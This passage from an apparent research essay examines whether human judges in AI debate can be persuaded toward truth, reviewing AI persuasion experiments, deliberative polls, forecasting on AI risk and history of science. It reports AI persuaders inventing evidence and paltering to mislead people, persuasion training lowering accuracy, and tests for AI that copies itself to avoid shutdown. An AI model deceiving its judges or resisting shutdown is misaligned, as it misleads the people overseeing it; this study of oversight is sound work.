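If Tomaino's finding applies to judges, it could help or harm debate, because a judge who argues back less is easier to talk out of a mistaken belief but also easier to mislead. An experimenter could measure this by telling some judges that the debaters are people and others that the debaters are AI systems.

### How long the change lasts

Several of these studies contacted participants again after weeks or months. The table includes a study of voters by Lin and colleagues (reported by PsyPost), in which chatbots argued for US presidential candidates.

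| Study | What people rated or did | Length of the argument | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory they believed | Three rounds | About 20 percent lower | Still present after two months |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | One conversation | About 10 points | 36 to 42 percent of it left after one month |
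| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | One conversation | Nearly 4 points | About a third of it left after some weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | Agreement with a policy | About 14 minutes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | Agreement with a policy | About 14 minutes | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
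| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI fundraiser | Donations to charity | About 10 minutes | 21.3 pence of £1 | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

The political results could all fit one declining curve, with a bit more than a third of the effect left after a month and about a seventh after most of a year. Some of the effect lasted, which suggests that participants had not merely said what the researchers wanted to hear.

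Belief in conspiracy theories seems to have drifted back toward its original level less than political opinions did, at least over two months. That may be because the AI had answered the believer's own reasons, and because people rarely come across new evidence about the moon landing but often hear new arguments about taxes or immigration. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of belief over the same period.

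The decline is also indirect evidence about whether participants changed frameworks. People who had adopted a new standard of evidence would apply it to whatever they read next, so their new opinions should last fairly well, whereas people who had only heard unfamiliar facts would forget many of them and move back toward their old opinions. The policy results look more like the second case. A minority of participants may still have adopted a new standard, because an average of 1.9 points could come from a few people who changed a great deal and many who returned to where they began.

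The decline does not affect a verdict given while the arguments are fresh, but it matters when the same people judge again. If a debater persuades the remedy judge to take trials seriously in March and the effect has faded by September, the next honest debater has to persuade the judge again. A model trained on fresh verdicts to imitate human judges might give trials more weight than the judges themselves would a few months later.

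#### Deep canvassing

The best-known evidence that a short conversation can have a lasting effect comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers talk with voters face to face, listening without judging and exchanging personal stories instead of reciting a case. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in a Miami field experiment published in 2016. Canvassers spoke with voters for about ten minutes about transgender rights and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The voters' attitudes toward transgender people remained more favorable three months later.

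In a later experiment on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants, Kalla and Broockman compared conversations that contained only arguments with similar ones that also included personal stories. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The version with stories had a small one, of 0.08 standard deviations, which lasted at least four months. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales.)

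This is hard to reconcile with the importance of facts in the AI experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that canvassing experiments have found durable effects, but their own human persuaders gained no advantage from telling stories and listening carefully, and the persuaders' effects had vanished by the follow-up. The settings differed, though. Their persuaders were fundraisers typing to strangers about policy, while the Miami canvassers talked about prejudice on doorsteps. Facts may be more relevant to a policy than to how someone feels about a group of people.

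Deep canvassing changes attitudes, probably by working within the voter's own framework. Voters already think it is wrong to judge people unfairly, and the conversation helps them see that this applies to people they had not considered. The method would suit a judge whose mistake comes from failing to apply their own values. On a factual question, it could easily do harm, because a debater with the wrong answer could use a moving story about someone whose back pain disappeared to persuade the judge.

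#### Eight weeks of covert argument

Repeated persuasion might change views that a single conversation can't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested one form of it with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

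Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On Kalla's two-option question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when a user happened to mention something relevant, so eight weeks of use may have included very little argument. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a long argument with a short one, and it can't show what eight weeks of sustained, open disagreement would do to someone's opinion, let alone to their standards of evidence. It does show that persuasion depends heavily on whether people set out to discuss the question at all.

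Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have carried over to the wider world. Unlike an ordinary chatbot user, a debate judge agrees in advance to read the arguments. Kalla's openly persuasive conversation is therefore the closer comparison, although the AI in it had no opponent.

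## Extended argument among citizens, forecasters and scientists

The AI conversations in the previous section lasted minutes, but changing how someone weighs evidence might take much longer. Researchers have studied voters who argued for a weekend and forecasters who argued for two months, and historians have traced scientific disputes that ran for decades. More time did not reliably bring people closer, but new evidence often did if both sides already trusted that kind of evidence.

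### A weekend of political discussion

Deliberative polling is a way to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to discuss it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to talk, and then survey them again. Participants read briefing materials that argue each side, meet in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. They never vote as a group, and their final answers are confidential.

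The political scientist James Fishkin and others used this method in an experiment called America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions but did not attend the event or receive the briefings. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10.

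Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. On each, most Democrats who took a position were on the opposite side from most Republicans who did, and at least 15 percent of each party chose the most extreme rating. The table shows some of the largest shifts.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
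| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's answers hardly changed. After adjusting for those changes, the parties came significantly closer, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. On a few others, including a Green New Deal, they ended up slightly further apart. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, by 13 points on a 100-point scale among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

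People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle of the scale on all 26 proposals. They could only move in that direction, so answering a little differently the second time would have produced some of this shift. The comparison with the control group allows for that, and the effect remained significant on every proposal.

These changes are far larger than those a few written arguments usually produce. But the participants were willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics, so they may be more open to persuasion than most people. The questions also had no agreed answers, so we can't tell from the results whether participants moved toward the truth.

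#### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
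| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

On immigration, where participants had moved most, a bit less than a third of the change remained. On foreign policy, about a sixth remained. Compared with the control group over the same period, the long-term effect of the weekend of argument on policy views seems to have disappeared, about as completely as the effect of a 14-minute conversation with an AI.

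More than a year after the weekend, the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. Fishkin and Bolotnyy's team attributes this to greater political engagement. People who become more engaged in politics may later judge new issues differently, but nobody tested whether these participants had changed what they counted as a good reason.

#### Reading the briefing or talking about it

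Participants in America in One Room read briefings, heard experts and talked with strangers, and no group did only one of these. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier deliberative polls that separated these activities, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

One of those polls, which Cynthia Farrar and others ran in New Haven, Connecticut, covered a proposed airport expansion and a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed the taxes first, so people who had not yet discussed a subject could be compared with those who had. Discussion changed views on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than views on the airport, which was already a local controversy.

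Fishkin and colleagues also argue that information alone is likely to backfire on partisan issues. This is a weaker reason to insist on discussion, because later researchers mostly failed to find a backfire effect, and AI persuaders that supplied many facts did change people's opinions. Facts may work better when they answer something the person has just said, which briefing materials cannot do. A judge who only reads a finished AI debate is much like someone reading a briefing, but a judge who can question the debaters gets at least part of the discussion.

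### When discussion makes groups more extreme

Discussion can also push people apart. People who already lean the same way tend to hold a more extreme version of their view after they talk, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with about 60 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

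Sunstein gives two causes of group polarization. People want to compare well with others in the group, so they move in the direction the group favors. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose three people each know three arguments for a policy and two against, and all 15 arguments are different. If each argument doubles or halves the odds that the policy is a good one, each person starts at 2 to 1 in favor, or a probability of 0.67. After they share everything, each knows nine arguments for and six against, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. The only mistake anyone has made in weighing the arguments is forgetting that a different group might have known different ones.

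If a moderator then adds three good arguments against the policy, everyone returns to 0.50. Deliberative polls do something similar with balanced briefings and mixed groups, and their confidential surveys reduce the pressure to conform. An AI debate balances the arguments by giving each side an advocate, but judges on a panel who talked to one another could again feel pressure to conform.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

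The judge in this remedy would probably need more than a weekend to think about the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, gave 22 people longer than that on a question where opinions differ enormously. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they spent April and May 2023 discussing whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and look for tests that could settle the matter.

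Eleven of the participants doubted that such a catastrophe was likely. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Most of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community.

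| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The participants read background material, wrote out their reasons, argued online and held video calls in which each tried to summarize the other's position. Their summaries were good, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. Argument accounts for only part of the small change in the table. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected.

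#### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most on average. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, were even weaker cruxes.

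Probability theory explains part of this. A person's probability of catastrophe must be at least as high as the probability that some event happens *and* catastrophe follows. Therefore:

probability of catastrophe if the event happens ≤ probability of catastrophe now / probability of the event

A skeptic who starts at 0.12 percent and thinks METR has a 10 percent chance of finding the dangerous abilities can rise to at most 1.2 percent if METR finds them. To reach the concerned group's 20 percent, the skeptic would need to see something they had given a probability of 0.6 percent or less. Similarly, someone in the concerned group who starts at 20 percent and is 90 percent sure that METR won't find the abilities cannot fall below about 11 percent if it doesn't.

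Only something they thought very unlikely can change the minds of people who are very confident and consistent. This may be why the search for cruxes was so disappointing. As the institute points out, if people knew of a question whose answer was likely to bring them closer together, they would already disagree less.

#### A larger tournament

The collaboration followed a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3 percent, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

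Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirmation of their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for a long time. They note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit if those people sincerely believed that AI will stay fairly safe until it becomes much more capable.

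By 2025 researchers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship to how much long-term risk they saw, so the results give neither side much reason to defer to the other.

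#### Different frameworks or missing evidence?

Some of this disagreement looks like a clash of frameworks. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future. A debater whose case depends on such an argument would have the same trouble with these skeptics as the correct debater has with the remedy judge.

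However, the two groups shared a standard of evidence, since the skeptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous AI seriously and the concerned group also cared about the results of such tests. Their estimates were also much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, with median probabilities of 30 and 40 percent. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. Much of their dispute was about timing and what would happen afterward, which no experiment in 2023 could settle.

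A reader of the institute's announcement also objected that the concerned group may trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. If so, the group does not have a different general standard and might just be making an exception for an idea it likes. The institute lists this as a question it still wants to study. I think missing evidence explains more of the deadlock than differences in frameworks do, although the skeptics' distrust of theory made the missing evidence matter more to them.

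More recent surveys are consistent with that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. This is a much milder event, so the agreement doesn't show that the earlier groups have converged. The same panel has also changed its view of AI's importance without any organized debate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who rated "technology of the century" the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38 to 53 percent between 2025 and 2026.

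### Kuhn on scientific revolutions

Scientists can often test their disagreements by experiment, while forecasters must wait for events. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scientists who had worked with an opponent reported that someone had changed their beliefs. Another 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each theory held. Few had abandoned their original theory.

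In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn offered a reason to expect this. Scientists in a field usually share what Kuhn called a paradigm, a set of model achievements from which they learn which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. When too many problems remain unsolved, some scientists develop a rival paradigm. Kuhn called the two paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral standard for comparing them.

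Kuhn argued that scientists with rival theories may disagree about what a theory must explain. Newton's early critics wanted to know how gravity could act across empty space, while many of his followers came to think a theory did not need to explain this. Rivals may also mean different things by the same word. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, so they and Copernicus would not have meant quite the same thing by "planet." Kuhn also wrote that scientists on opposite sides see different things when they look at the same objects, and he compared changing sides to a conversion.

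Several philosophers replied that this exaggerates the gap. Israel Scheffler observed that people can define a word differently and still use it to refer to the same thing, so both kinds of astronomer can point at Mars and compare predictions of where it will be next month. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we could not even recognize a framework as different unless we understood much of it, and that Kuhn himself describes old theories very well in modern language. This is a good argument against frameworks with nothing in common, but it doesn't rule out frameworks that overlap only partly.

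Kuhn later clarified that scientists on both sides want theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. They can still disagree about how to apply these values or which should count most. On this account, a debater can give a scientist good reasons to change sides but cannot prove that the scientist must.

Larry Laudan objected in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists rarely have to change everything at once. They can use their existing methods to evaluate a new theory, and later improve those methods using what they learned from the theory. At each stage something stays fixed and provides reasons for changing the rest. The painkiller trials changed the remedy judge's standards in this way.

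### How geologists accepted continental drift

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later drifted apart. Their coastlines seemed to fit together. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles had been found on both sides of the Atlantic, and countries that are now hot had traces of ancient glaciers.

Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea. They could explain the fossils with land bridges that had since sunk, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents. But some of the resistance was about method. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists believed in gathering observations and considering several hypotheses at once, and thought Wegener had started with a conclusion and collected support for it. She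 points out that the lack of a mechanism can't fully explain the rejection, because by the end of the 1920s Arthur Holmes had proposed a plausible mechanism, slow currents in the rock beneath the crust.

What eventually persuaded most of them was evidence from the ocean floor:

1. Molten rock rises at ridges in the middle of the oceans. As it cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field.
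2. The field reverses at irregular intervals, which geologists had dated from lava on land.
3. If new seafloor moves away from a ridge in both directions, it should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, with the same pattern on each side.
4. The widths of the stripes should match the time between reversals.

Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this idea in 1963, and Lawrence Morley reached it independently. Few scientists were convinced at first. In 1966, Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published measurements from the South Pacific in which the two sides of a ridge were almost mirror images. Mud samples from the seabed recorded the same sequence of reversals. Within a few years, most earth scientists accepted that the continents move.

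Many opponents changed sides quickly once this evidence arrived, half a century after Wegener proposed the theory. Geophysicists already trusted magnetic measurements of this kind, much as the remedy judge would trust a pain diary, so they could accept the theory without deciding that Wegener had argued in the right way or that fossils and coastlines should have been enough. This is therefore mainly a case of belief change within a framework, even though it transformed geology. It also shows that a framework can delay acceptance of a correct theory. Better arguments about the evidence available in 1930 might have persuaded more geologists decades earlier, but a judge at the time would probably have sided with Wegener's critics.

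### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because anyone convinces the opponents. Kuhn quoted this remark, now called Planck's principle. If it were generally true, argument would be unlikely to change a judge's framework.

Continental drift supplies examples for and against Planck's prediction. Jeffreys lived until 1989 and never accepted that the continents had moved. But J. Tuzo Wilson, who had also opposed drift, changed his mind at about 50 and became one of the theory's most important contributors. Peter Messeri examined earth scientists' publications and found in 1988 that older scientists had not resisted the theory in the way Planck predicted. Established scientists were prominent among its early supporters, perhaps because they had less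 to lose.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied whether British scientists accepted evolution in the decade after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin provide the best modern support for Planck in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active and compared their research areas with similar ones whose leaders survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the area. Other scientists, many of them new to the area, published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

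This suggests that eminent scientists can hold a field back, but it is not evidence that they were impossible to convince. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Most of the newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in that person's own field, and were not followers of a rejected theory waiting for its opponent to die. A judge in an AI debate doesn't control who may enter the argument, so AI debate has no close equivalent to this obstacle.

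### What it takes to replace a concept

Science teachers routinely have to change their students' frameworks. In 1982 George Posner, Kenneth Strike, Peter Hewson and William Gertzog drew on Kuhn to explain why students find such changes hard. They proposed that students give up a concept only when they are dissatisfied with it and have an alternative that they can understand, find believable and expect to be useful. Refuting a concept makes students dissatisfied with it but does not give them such an alternative.

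Consider a book lying on a table. According to physics, the table pushes up on the book. Many students don't believe this, because they think a table is just in the way and cannot push anything. The physics education researcher John Clement used a series of comparisons to help them:

1. The teacher asks a student to press down on a spring. The student can feel it push back.
2. The book goes on a thick piece of foam, which sinks a little and holds it up like a spring.
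3. The book goes on a thin, flexible board, which bends.
4. The teacher returns to the table and suggests that it bends too, by an amount too small to see. Reflecting a beam of light off the table can make the bending visible.

At each step, the student only has to extend something they already accept a little further. If the teacher just repeated the correct answer, the student would have no way to connect it to what they know about tables. With the remedy judge, a debater might start with colds, which the judge knows go away untreated, then move to other illnesses and finally to back pain.

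Even so, students often complete a course without changing their ideas. Richard Hake compared tests of basic mechanics from 62 courses with more than 6,500 students in 1998. Hake divided each class's improvement by the most it could have improved:

gain = (average score after − average score before) / (100 − average score before)

Traditional courses had an average gain of 0.23, while courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40 percent would therefore typically finish at about 54 percent after traditional teaching and 69 percent after interactive teaching. Hake did not assign students to courses at random, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the teachers who chose each method. Even after months of interactive teaching, students made only about half the possible improvement.

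People may also keep the old concept alongside the new one. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college-educated adults to judge scientific statements as quickly as possible. The adults were slower and less accurate when a statement conflicted with childhood intuitions. For instance, it is easier to confirm that the Moon goes around the Earth than that the Earth goes around the Sun. A judge who has learned why trials matter might likewise fall back on personal experience when tired or short of time.

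Andrea diSessa argues that students have many loosely connected ideas rather than coherent theories to replace, and that they use whichever idea a problem brings to mind. If judges are like this, their standards of evidence may vary with how a debater presents a question. That would make it easier for a debater to find a contradiction in a judge's beliefs, but harder to produce a change that lasts.

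### A belief about multiplication

Mathematicians can give up a widely held belief much faster. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. In 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, told a Moscow seminar that he believed no method could do substantially better. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster method within about a week, and Kolmogorov accepted it.

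In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying two *n*-digit whole numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. For numbers with a million digits, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. In an October 2026 note on OpenAI's new algorithm, Harvey describes a widespread belief that *n* log *n* was the best possible, which the algorithm disproves. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), an OpenAI model found ways to multiply whole numbers, and to compute a related operation called the Fourier transform, in very slightly fewer steps.

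People who had expected the opposite did not need to change their standards to accept this. They already agreed that a proof of a faster method would refute the belief, no matter how many experts held it or who or what wrote the proof. They could also check each step of the proof separately, as the judge could check a single pixel in the photograph game. Software can do some of this checking. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's later and more complete result on the Fourier transform came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A judge who cannot follow such a proof must still decide whether to trust the software and whether the statement it verified is the one under debate.

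Even mathematicians can lack shared standards. In the 1920s L. E. J. Brouwer rejected existence proofs that gave no way to construct the object, and David Hilbert refused to give such proofs up. No theorem could settle the dispute, because the two disagreed about what counted as a proof. Most mathematicians kept using the methods Brouwer rejected, while a minority developed mathematics without them.

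## Whether correct arguments persuade more than incorrect ones

Kolmogorov gave up a belief about multiplication because a student had found a faster method, and nobody could have demonstrated the opposite equally well. Few arguments are so one-sided. A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may be just as good at talking them into one, so evidence that people change their minds doesn't show that debate works. If judges are equally easy to move in either direction, training will reward the more skillful debater, whether or not that debater is honest.

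### Measuring the truth advantage

The truth advantage is the extent to which correct arguments persuade more than incorrect ones of equal effort and skill. To measure it, an experimenter can take a question with a known answer and have the same persuader argue the correct side with some people and the incorrect side with others. Then:

truth advantage = average shift toward the truth after correct arguments − average shift away from it after incorrect arguments

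If correct arguments move people 12 points and incorrect ones move them 9, the truth advantage is 3 points. For the comparison to be fair, the people who hear correct arguments need to start with beliefs similar to those of the people who hear incorrect ones. Believers and skeptics may differ in how easily they trust a stranger, for example, and someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale has little room to move up.

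In 2026, Costello and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of correct and incorrect arguments in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for the theory with a random half of them and against it with the rest. The researchers let the AI invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A fact-checking AI rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so the case against a theory was nearly always correct.

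| Experiment | AI model | Shift toward the theory when the AI argued for it | Shift away when the AI argued against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
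| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

When the AI was free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance, and in the fourth the direction depended on the model. (The table leaves out a fourth model in that experiment, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.)

Large changes were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, though the averages hide this. In the first experiment, 16 percent of them moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for a theory. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern. This could matter a great deal for debate, because a judge who starts at 80 in favor of the wrong answer has to move more than 30 points to change their verdict. But part of the difference may come from the scale. Participants in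 the first experiment started at about 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The experiments also excluded anyone who started at 80, so they can't show how far such a person would move.

Participants in the first two experiments thought the misleading AI made stronger arguments, gave them more new information, and was less adversarial. This may be another reason to ask judges what they now believe instead of which side argued better. People who trusted AI more also moved further in either direction, so recruiting receptive judges would make debates more influential without making the verdicts more accurate.

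Truth did have a clear advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory raised that share by at most 9 points, although private beliefs moved about equally in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say when others can hold them to it. Judges who had to defend their verdicts publicly might be more careful too, but the experiment didn't test verdicts.

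### What happens when the AI has to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23 to 6 percent, and the effect of those arguments fell by about two-thirds. Its arguments against the theories remained about as persuasive as before.

Some of this came from the AI abandoning its assigned side. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it did not really try, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as without the accuracy rule.

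It could do this because a speaker can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. A debater defending the herbal remedy could truthfully say that thousands of people felt better after taking it, but leave out that most people with back pain feel better after a few weeks anyway. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find no errors. Without the accuracy rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points.

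GPT-5.2 went further than the accuracy rule without being told to. When researchers asked it to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations, and it lowered belief by 14 points on average. This is good for chatbot users, but it is weak evidence about judges, because the improvement came from what the AI was willing to argue. The participants were no better at recognizing a false argument. A debater assigned the wrong answer can't switch sides without losing, and a rule against false claims would help only if someone could tell when the debater had broken it.

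### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Optimizing an AI to persuade can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers checked 466,769 factual claims from conversations about political issues. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion the most, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-source persuaders, this raised the average effect on opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

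Other changes reduced accuracy more. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling the newer version to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but 62 percent of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The false claims were probably a by-product and not what persuaded people. A model that tries to make as many factual claims as possible may run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not increase persuasiveness except by raising the total number of claims.

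The experiments concerned political opinions with no known correct side, so they don't measure the truth advantage. They do suggest that a persuader with no opponent loses little or no influence by being inaccurate. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to make inaccuracy a disadvantage.

### Logic problems, where truth usually wins

Research on group reasoning gives a much more favorable picture. It often uses problems like this one:

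Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

Most people answer that there is no way to know, because the problem doesn't say whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If she is married, then her look at Patrick is the one the question asks about. If she isn't, then Paul's look at her is.

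Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people a single written argument against their answer to this problem. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 39 percent switched to the correct one. None of the 19 who had solved the problem gave up the correct answer.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of correct arguments, because people who solve the problem alone are probably better reasoners and harder to fool. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by asking whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which does depend on whether Linda is married. Most people again said there was no way to know, which was now correct. When the researchers showed them the same arguments as before, only 1 of 26 people switched to "yes," compared with 42 percent of those who had started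 with the wrong answer to the original question. The same wording persuaded far more people when the argument was valid.

Among people who gave the wrong answer, those most confident in their reasons were more likely to change their minds than those who were less confident (46 percent against 30 percent). In the death penalty experiments, by contrast, people with firm views found ways to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a short, clear argument can persuade someone before they begin looking for objections.

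Discussion helps too. In all 11 student groups where at least one member had solved the problem, the whole group adopted the correct answer, including five groups where only one member had found it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins." Many students could then solve similar problems alone, so they had learned how to reason about them and hadn't just copied an answer.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) found the same thing in groups of about 19 students. In one group, the correct answer spread from 2 of its 14 members. Seeing one another's answers did not help groups that could not talk. However, a group that started without the correct answer never found it through discussion.

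Claidière and colleagues also passed arguments along chains of people. Each person who changed their mind wrote an argument for the next person, and after eight rounds the arguments were as convincing as at the start. People seem to have rebuilt the reasoning, since 18 of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument wrote out a complete one.

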